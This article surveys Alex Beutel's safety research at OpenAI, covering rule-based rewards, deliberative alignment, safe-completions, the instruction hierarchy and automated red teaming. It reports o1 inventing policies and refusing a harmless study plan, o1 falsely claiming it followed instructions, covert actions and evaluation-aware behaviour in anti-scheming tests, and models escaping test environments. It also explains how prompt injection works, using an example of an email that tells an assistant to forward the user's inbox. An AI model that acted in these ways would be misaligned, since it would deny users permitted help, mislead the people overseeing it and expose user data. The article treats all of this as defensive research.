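# Alex Beutel's role in OpenAI's safety research

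## From Google to OpenAI: his appointment, remit and colleagues

Alex Beutel is a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI. He joined in June 2023 after almost seven years at Google, and in June 2026 he described himself as the leader of OpenAI's Safety Research teams. These teams develop ways to train and test language models so that they withhold help with serious harm but still help with legitimate requests. The teams are part of Safety Systems, the organisation responsible for making OpenAI's models safe to deploy.

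OpenAI has published a good deal of this work, and Beutel co-authored much of it. His papers cover rule-based rewards (scoring a model's answers against specific written rules), deliberative alignment (training a model to recall the safety policy and reason about it before it answers) and safe-completions (answers that help as far as the policy allows). He also co-authored papers on the instruction hierarchy (an order of priority for conflicting instructions), automated attacks on chatbots, and whether a chatbot treats users differently because of their names. These papers have between four and fifteen authors, so they are better evidence of what he worked on than of what he did himself. The main evidence for what he leads comes from Beutel himself, in his CV, last updated on 26 May 2025, and his personal website as it stood on 29 June 2026.

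### At Google

Beutel finished his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016, and his research there was partly about fraud on large websites. He studied the sites' users as a graph, a network of accounts and the things they like, follow or rate. Fraud can be detected in such a network because accounts under one person's control tend to act together. As an intern at Facebook, he used a new clustering method to detect synchronised bursts of fake Page Likes, and Facebook patented the technique.

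Google Research hired Beutel as a research scientist in August 2016 and promoted him to senior in October 2017, staff in April 2019 and senior staff in April 2021. He co-founded a Responsible ML (machine learning) team there, which worked on the fairness and safety of the systems in Google's products. He grew it to more than 15 researchers and engineers and managed about half of them directly. He calls himself the team's research lead in his CV but writes on his website that he co-led it. By his count, the work led to more than 50 launches.

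One of his projects concerned fairness in rankings. A recommender system, such as one that picks videos for a viewer, can rank one group's items lower even when viewers like them as much as anybody else's. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), Beutel and ten colleagues measured this by taking pairs of items, one of which the user had clicked, and checking how often the system had ranked the clicked item higher. If that happened less often when the clicked item came from a particular group, the system was underrating that group. The team then added a penalty for this gap to the system's training. According to Beutel, the method went into a large-scale production recommender.

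The other strand was robustness, a system's ability to keep working when given awkward or hostile input. *CAT-Gen* (2020), which he co-wrote, dealt with adversarial text, wording that makes a classifier go wrong. Crude attacks swap letters or single words. CAT-Gen used a text generator to rewrite a whole sentence while changing one attribute that should not affect the classification, for instance turning a favourable review of a kitchen tool into a favourable review of a phone. If the classifier's sentiment label changes, it has been relying on the wrong cue, and the generated sentences can be used as training data to correct it.

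Beutel's work on robustness and fairness continues at OpenAI. On his website, he lists OpenAI's 2024 paper on automated red teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the fault) under the same heading as CAT-Gen. He groups the paper on first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using a chatbot, with the ranking paper. The fairness grouping seems only partly right to me, because a video-maker whose work is ranked and a chatbot's user are in quite different positions. The two robustness papers are clearly alike, since in both a machine writes the attacks.

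Beutel's last role at Google, safety research lead for Bard, was the closest to his current work. Google opened the chatbot to the public in March 2023, three months before he left.

### What he leads at OpenAI

Beutel does not explain in the CV or on the website how OpenAI came to hire him. In the CV, he dates each of his four ranks at Google but lists his OpenAI titles in a single entry running from June 2023, "Member of Technical Staff, Tech Lead, Manager". The first of those titles is common at the company. He was leading Safety Research by May 2025, but he may not have done so from his first day.

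His work in the first months is consistent with a robustness specialist finding his place. In November and December 2023 he gave talks titled "Practical Robustness" at two research workshops. That year he also co-wrote, with fifteen others, an OpenAI white paper on how to govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. His 2025 CV lists agents as one of his two areas of focus.

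A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, describes the groups he works in. Safety Systems is responsible for making sure that the company's best models are safe to deploy, and Safety Research improves the methods for getting "robust, safe behavior" into them. OpenAI is concerned both with people misusing a model and with misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its makers did not intend. It wanted the new technical lead to set new research directions, such as teaching a model "safety common sense", building tests that would expose misalignment or hidden goals, and finding ways for people to oversee long-running tasks. The job also includes putting new methods into the training of OpenAI's core models, so the research is meant for use in products, much like the work of Beutel's team at Google.

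In May 2025 Beutel described his remit as safety training, robustness, safety reasoning and interpretability, with "a particular focus right now on robustness and agents". In June 2026 he listed safety training, robustness, oversight, interpretability and model policy. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Oversight covers how people, often with the help of other models, check what a model is doing. Model policy means deciding how a model should behave.

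I don't think the loss of safety reasoning means much. Each list is one sentence of self-description, and the topic may have become part of safety training as more models came to reason before answering. The additions are more significant, especially model policy, because someone who leads both safety training and model policy helps decide what the policy is as well as how to make a model follow it.

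Andrea Vallone had previously led that team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she founded Model Policy during her three years at OpenAI and spent the last year on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cites company data indicating that more than a million users a week were talking to ChatGPT about suicide. It also cites a WIRED report that Vallone would leave at the end of 2025. She joined Anthropic, a rival company, to work under Jan Leike, who had left a senior safety post at OpenAI in May 2024.

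Beutel's list omitted model policy before her departure and included it afterwards. He may have taken over from her, but The Decoder names no successor, Beutel does not say when model policy was added, and somebody else could have run the team in between.

### The training terms

Safety training is first on both of Beutel's lists, and the papers on it require knowledge of a few techniques. A language model is initially trained to predict text and does not yet reliably answer or decline questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further to imitate example answers.

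Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare answers from the model and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use a grader, a language model that judges whether an answer has a stated property, such as containing an apology or instructions for making a weapon.

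Over-refusal is declining a request that the safety policy allows. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a computer because the question contains the word "kill". Training that rewards refusals too freely causes over-refusal, but a model rewarded only for helpfulness will also assist with harmful requests.

### Colleagues

Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems until 2024, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Beutel and his colleagues published most of this work during their tenures, and he wrote papers with both. The table shows his most visible collaborators; HealthBench, which appears in it twice, tests how well models handle questions about health.

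| Colleague | Position | Papers with Beutel |
|---|---|---|
| Lilian Weng | Head of Safety Systems until 2024; later joined the start-up Thinking Machines | Rule-based rewards; instruction hierarchy; red teaming; first-person fairness |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems from 2024 until his departure, which WIRED reported in July 2026 | Rule-based rewards; instruction hierarchy; red teaming; first-person fairness; deliberative alignment; HealthBench |
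| Saachi Jain | Leader of safety teams; interim head of Safety Systems from July 2026 | Deliberative alignment; safe-completions |
| Eric Wallace | First-listed author on the instruction hierarchy | Instruction hierarchy; deliberative alignment |
| Andrea Vallone | Founder of Model Policy; later joined Anthropic | Rule-based rewards; deliberative alignment; safe-completions; HealthBench |
| Mia Glaese | Head of alignment; Vice-President of Research and Safety from July 2026 | Deliberative alignment |

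The order of names on these papers is weak evidence of what Beutel did. In machine learning, the first place usually goes to whoever did most of the work, and the last places to senior people who guided it. Beutel is first on the red-teaming paper, which he wrote with Kai Xiao, Heidecke and Weng, and second of ten on first-person fairness. He is last on the instruction hierarchy, second to last on deliberative alignment, just before Glaese, and third from last on rule-based rewards. This is roughly what one would expect of a research manager who still does some research, but teams apply the convention loosely, and it cannot show who had which idea.

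Many of these people have since left OpenAI. The 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, one of the group's main papers, had ten authors. By the end of July 2026, five of them had left or were leaving, and Beutel was among those who stayed. Weng and John Schulman had moved to Thinking Machines, and Vallone had moved to Anthropic. Heidecke was leaving, as was Joshua Achiam, who had led a team called Mission Alignment before he became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

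### The reorganisation of July 2026

Heidecke's exit, which WIRED reported in July 2026, came as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Glaese and created the title of Vice-President of Research and Safety for her. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while the company looked for a permanent one.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the merger by saying he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). He also cited OpenAI's faster model training and shorter intervals between releases, and spoke of "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (Gizmodo, *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*).

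According to The Next Web, critics think the merger takes away too much of the safety team's independence. They argue that a safety team that reports to the head of research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports directly to top leadership. They can also point to three teams that OpenAI has dissolved: Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in May 2024; AGI Readiness in October 2024; and Mission Alignment in February 2026. When Leike left Superalignment, he wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

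Chen and the critics could both be right, because they are talking about different stages of a model's development. People who change how a model learns have to be involved before training starts, so working inside research helps them, while anyone who has to declare a finished model unfit for release needs some distance from the people who built it. Most of the work Beutel's teams have published is about changing how models learn, so Chen's argument suits them better than it suits the people who run the final tests. Gizmodo, in an otherwise sardonic article, concedes that it has no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to ship products sooner.

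The structure had not settled by August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* mentions another WIRED report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams that oversee alignment for the company's most powerful models, just as news broke that some of those models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Axios also reports that Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams and one of Beutel's co-authors on the white paper about agents, left in July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team in July. That team assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

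The Next Web, Gizmodo and Engadget do not mention Beutel in their accounts of the July changes. If Safety Research stayed within Safety Systems, he would have come to report to Glaese through Jain, and he had written papers with both. The last dated evidence of his position is his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The list of signatories, which GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*, names Beutel under OpenAI, without a title. It also names Jain, as "Head of Safety", and four more of his co-authors on deliberative alignment, all still at OpenAI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, gives Jain the same title. Beutel's entry does not make clear whether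 he still led Safety Research on 28 July.

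## Training models to follow written safety rules

In 2024 and 2025 Beutel co-wrote three papers on how to make a model follow a company's written policy on harmful requests. The usual method, having people compare answers, had proved clumsy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

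A worse failure followed when the first model the team trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the examples for safe requests included a low-rated refusal, so the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety examples made up about 1% of the reward model's data, and the team noticed the fault only after training had finished.

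### Scoring answers rule by rule

Mu and colleagues addressed this by putting the rules directly into the reward, without first passing them through human rankings. They start with a policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of response. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who talks about wanting to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their distress but doesn't provide any method of suicide. The model should comply with a request to translate or classify a text about crime.

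The researchers then split each type of response into propositions, statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader receives the request, the answer and one proposition, and outputs yes or no. The probability of "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate at narrow questions like these than at applying a long policy all at once. The total reward is a sum:

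R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c)

Here p is the request and c is the answer. R_rm is the score from a reward model that has learned only about helpfulness, φ_i is the probability that proposition i is true, and w_i is the weight of that proposition. (A few extra terms combine several propositions into an overall class, such as "ideal".)

The weights must be large enough to overrule the helpfulness score when the two conflict. To find them, the team had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as moralising, and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy fixes the order of the four, so nobody has to rank them by hand. The team then chose the weights that minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which answer a should beat answer b:

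L(w) = average of max(0, 1 + R_tot(p, b) − R_tot(p, a))

A pair costs nothing once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Otherwise the loss is the shortfall.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for malware, and the weights are +2 for "refuses", −2 for "judgemental" and −3 for "complies".

| Answer | R_rm | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Rule-based part | R_tot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
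| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +1.6 | 2.1 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.9 | −0.9 |

The malware scores 1.5 points higher than the polite refusal on helpfulness alone, and that pair has a loss of 2.5. With the rules added, each answer scores 1.5 points higher than the next and the loss is zero. If the weights were half as large, the order would still be right, but the polite refusal would score only 0.7 points higher than the judgemental one. That pair would have a loss of 0.3, so fitting would increase the weights.

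The method needed few human safety labels. The researchers marked 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's prompts. But the method needs a strong grader. The largest model they tried judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

To test the trained models, researchers on the team rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The requests included 283 that should be answered and 70 that should get a hard refusal. The table gives these ratings and, in the last column, an automatic score on 790 harmful prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.

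| Safety training | Answers not unsafe | Safe requests not refused | F1 | WildChat answers not unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

Rule-based rewards cut needless refusals from about 15% to 3%, but they allowed some unsafe answers, while human data had allowed none. The F1 score weights the two errors equally, though a company worried about weapons might consider unsafe answers worse. F1 also overstates how well the model without safety training performs. That model scored within 1.3 points of the best model here but gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the harmful WildChat prompts.

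The automatic scores have their own weakness because they reuse the propositions from training. If the grader overlooks some kind of harm, the model can learn to produce it and the test will miss it too. The team therefore ran other classifiers on the WildChat answers. Meta's Llama Guard 2 marked 4.8% of the rule-based model's answers as unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the model trained with human safety data. Under the propositions, the rates were 4.0% and 0.2%. The model with human data was safer by both measures, but the gap was about fourfold with Llama Guard 2 and twentyfold with the propositions.

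The basic idea is older than Beutel's time at OpenAI. The company's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, describes "rule-based reward models", in which GPT-4 graded answers against a written rubric and the grades supplied extra reward during RLHF. Mu and colleagues do not cite that report, but they do cite Sparrow, a 2022 project by Glaese and colleagues. Sparrow also broke good behaviour into rules, but it relied on more than 14,000 conversations with human annotations. The 2024 paper's contribution is its method of combining many small machine judgements using fitted weights, and Beutel shares the credit for that with his co-authors.

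Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, because they are hard to reduce to yes-or-no questions. Safety training was also limited because the model never saw the rules. They were used only in the reward, so the model had to infer the policy from the scores of its answers.

### Putting the policy into the model's reasoning

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a written chain of thought before answering, made a different approach possible. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its safety policy to its first reasoning models, the o-series, so that they could apply it in their chain of thought.

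The researchers start with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful, but without any safety data. They take a request with a known safety category, such as illegal activity, and place the policy for that category in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model then reasons about the request and answers it. A judge model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples.

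The researchers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Because the model must reason from the policy without seeing it, it learns the rules themselves as well as how to apply them. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the judge scores new answers against the policy. No person writes or labels the answers. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, this matters because fewer people are qualified to label answers as models become more capable.

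In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a payment method that the police cannot trace. The user writes the request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text, identifies it as a request for help breaking the law, goes through the policy and concludes that it must refuse.

In its system card for o1, a public summary of safety tests, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought. On a set of difficult harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, against 71% of GPT-4o's. o1 did this without refusing more of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. It complied with 94% of them, and GPT-4o with 92%. When requests included images, o1 complied with 96% of the harmless ones, against 48% for GPT-4o, but slightly fewer of its answers were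 safe (96% against 99%).

OpenAI also tested the method against jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The improvement was clearest on StrongREJECT, a test that scores a model against the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* argues from the published chart that the method does not fully solve even ordinary chat refusals, since o1 scores only about 95%.

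These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides their safety training. Halstead and Westover report in a blog post that OpenAI trained o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, without the reinforcement-learning stage, yet it scored 93% on the difficult requests and 98% on XSTest, slightly better than o1 on both. The benefit on those tests therefore probably came from the fine-tuning or from reasoning itself, rather than from the judge's rewards.

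A model that relies on its memory of the rules can also invent one. OpenAI used a monitor to search about 100,000 chains of thought from the o1 family for signs of deception. The monitor flagged 180 cases, and 91 of them involved an invented policy. In one, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that this was a form of academic cheating and refused.

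Halstead and Westover are more concerned that the judge scores the final answer during reinforcement learning without seeing the chain of thought. This avoids encouraging reasoning written to please the judge, but it also means that a model can gain reward by misdescribing how it reached an answer. They asked o1 and o1-preview to do a long calculation by hand and then say whether they had skipped any steps. Over five versions of the prompt, with about 30 runs of each, o1 falsely claimed to have followed the instructions 123 times and o1-preview 61 times. This fits their theory, but the test was informal and o1 may have had other training that o1-preview lacked.

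In *On Deliberative Alignment*, thezvi raises a broader objection. He thinks the method is excellent for teaching a model a set of rules but frightening as a main strategy for alignment. He worries that using a model to judge the answers of similar models during training could entrench an early misunderstanding, with people checking the results only afterwards. He also notes that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without this training, so attackers had not yet adapted to it.

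Later work tested the method on more serious misconduct. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* covers 26 evaluations of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. With deliberative alignment, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that drop may be due to the tests themselves, because the researchers also found that models behave better when their reasoning shows awareness of being evaluated. The Decoder reports that when the researchers trained a model further for performance alone, deceptive actions increased again and its reasoning mentioned the safety policy less often.

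In 2026, researchers outside OpenAI examined the approach on other models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* passes a stronger model's reasoning to a weaker one and traces the remaining unsafe behaviour to the model as it was before safety training. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* reports that STAR-1, a model that reasons over policies, refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". The paper's alternative method handled that request correctly but sometimes mishandled requests containing "kill", so the problem is not unique to policy-based reasoning.

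*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the form of the policy. A rule against helping with hacking, for example, fits badly when a teacher wants students to attack a practice website that the teacher runs. The authors add worked cases to the rules, much as a court uses precedents, and report that this improves safety without reducing helpfulness. None of these three studies tests OpenAI's own models, but the last one illustrates how a model can follow a policy exactly and still give a poor answer if the policy did not foresee the case.

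### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's refusal policies had a similar difficulty. Under them, the model judged whether a request was acceptable, then either answered in full or refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how much this depended on wording. OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question in detail when it was phrased neutrally but refused when the phrasing sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for identical information.

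The problem is worst for dual-use requests, including many in biology and computer security, where a detailed answer has legitimate uses but could also help someone do harm. A policy based only on the request must either turn away students and professionals or risk giving dangerous detail to someone with a good cover story.

Yuan and colleagues applied the safety test to the model's answer instead of the user's request. They kept the two training stages of deliberative alignment but changed the fine-tuning examples so that the model chooses among three kinds of response. It answers directly if the request is harmless. If the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives a safe-completion, a general answer that leaves out operational detail. If it cannot safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

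The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where the reward for each answer is a product:

r = h × s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's interests in another way, such as giving a clear explanation and a lawful alternative.

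Take a user who asks how thieves break into cars. The scores are again invented.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for one model of car | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice for owners | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Rule-based rewards add the helpfulness and safety scores, so enough helpfulness could in principle make up for a safety penalty. Multiplying the scores gives no reward to an answer with a safety score of zero, however helpful it is, and little to a bare refusal. But an answer that strays slightly over the line, with h at 0.95 and s at 0.8, would still get 0.76 and beat the overview. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how harshly the safety model scores minor violations.

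OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The old version required the model to refuse anything that sought or closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model must consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. It may describe car thieves' methods in general terms, for example, but should refuse even general information if a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

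To measure the effect of the training, the researchers built two models in the style of OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to refuse and the other trained in safe-completion. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. The researchers also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. The second comparison used models released to users, but GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

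Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and graders scored every answer. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illegal activity. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

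Helpfulness also rose. In the controlled pair, it rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point, on a scale of 1 to 4, on malicious ones. The scale exaggerates the gain on malicious prompts because it gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model that adds a few sentences of advice to its refusals will gain a point or more. The graders also scored helpfulness only for answers they had marked as safe.

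Yuan and colleagues measured how common the remaining unsafe answers were and how harmful they were. A grader without OpenAI's policy rated the harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The controlled models differed in the same direction. On these prompts, safe-completion training matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

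The policy and the main graders all came from OpenAI, so a model could score well by learning the company's own view of harm. The best check on this is a test in which human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing the policy. In the controlled pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, with 90% of answers judged safe against 85%. OpenAI still chose the prompts and ran the study, but the reviewers applied their own idea of safety and reached much the same result as the graders.

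The paper shows that OpenAI used safe-completions in GPT-5 in August 2025, but it does not establish whether later models use them. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim in *ALTSTEER*, but argue that training a model to behave this way is expensive and has to be repeated for each model. They instead adjust a model's internal activity as it writes, so that the answer begins as a refusal and turns towards a constructive alternative. Their experiments use small Llama and Qwen models and so cannot confirm OpenAI's figures, but they also measure how often the "safe" alternative itself contains harmful information, which is a suitable test for safe-completions.

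## Testing and protecting models: conflicting instructions, automated attacks and bias by name

Rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and safe-completions all deal with a user who asks for something harmful. But an assistant that reads email or searches the web also takes in text from strangers, which can contain instructions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read out the latest email. The email proposes a meeting at ten, but also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the sender. The user's request is harmless, but if the assistant obeys the email, it will give away the user's private messages. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in an email, web page or file to get the model to follow them.

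### An order of priority for instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to models often giving a stranger's text as much authority as the developer's. A model receives the developer's system message, the user's messages and the output of tools such as a web search in one long sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. The paper compares this equal treatment to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

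"The Instruction Hierarchy" gives the system message the highest priority, followed by user messages and then tool output. A lower-priority instruction is "aligned" if it fits the instructions above it, and "misaligned" if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. For example, asking a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish is aligned, but telling it to sell a car for a dollar or explain an equation from fluid dynamics is misaligned. The model should follow aligned instructions, ignore misaligned ones, and refuse only when it has no other way to proceed.

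The team built training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different priority levels and trained the model being taught the hierarchy to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instructions. In the email example, it would report the meeting without forwarding anything.

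The team trained an attacking model to produce injections for web pages, rewarding it whenever it confused its target. They left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password from the system message, to see whether the model would resist them anyway.

They then compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trained with these examples and one without. Training on the examples improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on the kinds of attack left out of training. General ability stayed about the same. Training also worked far better than explaining the order of priority in the system message.

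The training also led to some over-refusal. The trained model did worse than the other model on two of four tests with harmless requests. One of the two consisted of innocent questions about the system message, such as whether the assistant had a browser, and the other consisted of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The authors had designed both tests to be difficult and did not expect ordinary users to notice a change.

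A more basic limitation is that the team trained the model never to follow instructions it found while browsing or using a tool. This rule is safe but too broad, since a user may well want an assistant to work through a to-do list emailed by a colleague. The team also expected powerful attacks to keep succeeding.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the 2024 hierarchy the first training-based response to prompt injection. That is a little generous, because Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which Chen and others trained models to ignore instructions in the user's input. Wallace and colleagues added several levels and let the model follow lower-level instructions when they fit with higher-level ones.

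The method also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged text will also trust an attacker's text if the surrounding software labels it as privileged.

OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, with Beutel among the authors, express the new order as a rule about sets of answers. B₀ is the set of all possible answers, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions at level i, counting from the top:

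Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-priority instruction only if some answer can satisfy both it and the higher-priority ones. If the developer requires JSON, a data format, and the user wants the contents in French, the model can do both. If the user wants plain prose instead of JSON, the model can't satisfy both instructions, so it follows the developer's.

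Guo and colleagues wanted to stop models from learning shortcuts. A model that refuses whenever it sees a password will pass many security tests without learning which instructions take priority. In some tasks, therefore, the password was not confidential, and refusing to reveal it counted as a failure. If another language model does the grading, the model in training may also learn to fool the grader, so the team used tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as always including the word "kiwi". An attacking model wrote the lower-priority message, tried it on the model in training and revised it.

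This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model averaged 95.0% on over-refusal tests when training included the tasks that penalised refusal, and 83.1% when it didn't. However, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference also declined.

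The retrained model scored 100% on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, up from 44%, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers adapt. In a better test, 127 paid workers could refine their attacks as they went and earned a bonus for success. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. The team also trained an attacking model against the retrained GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate rose over time.

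Researchers are still building training sets of this kind. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) runs each of two text-processing instructions as a program, which gives a correct and an incorrect answer without a grader.

### Finding varied attacks automatically

Both hierarchy papers rely on models that generate attacks for training data. The attacks need to be varied, because a defence trained on one trick may fail against another. If developers reward an attacking model only for success, it finds an attack that works and repeats it almost word for word. A model that is simply asked for attacks produces many kinds, but nearly all fail.

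*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates choosing a goal from searching for an attack. A language model first produces a long list of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting an existing collection of attacks people had attempted. The method uses rule-based rewards, giving a grader a specific yes-or-no question for each goal. If the goal is to make a chatbot recommend daily exercise to someone who asked about something else, the grader checks whether the answer recommends it.

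The attacking model then makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. Its reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length

R_success measures whether the attack worked. R_example keeps the first attempt close to a sample request for the attack's goal, so that the variety of the goals carries over to the attacks. R_difference applies to later attempts and, before some rescaling, is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier one, so an attack with a similarity of 0.9 would earn 0.1. R_length penalises long attacks, because the model had learned to make attacks look original by adding irrelevant text.

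Two attacks on different subjects can use the same trick, which makes it harder to measure how similar they are. The researchers represent each attack as a list of numbers, remove the part that reflects its goal, and compare the rest, which mostly reflects style.

They tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In one experiment the attackers tried to elicit unsafe answers, and in the other they planted irrelevant instructions in tool outputs. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal. A higher style score means more varied attacks.

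| Attacking model | Unsafe answers: success | Unsafe answers: style score | Injection: success | Injection: style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no further training | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.05 | – | – |
| Earlier "curiosity" method | 69% | 0.21 | – | – |
| Separate goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
| Repeated attempts, any difference rewarded | 86% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.50 |
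| Repeated attempts, difference in style rewarded | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

The second and third methods have no injection results because they need one general test of harm. Whether an injection has worked depends on what the user asked for, so each goal needs its own question.

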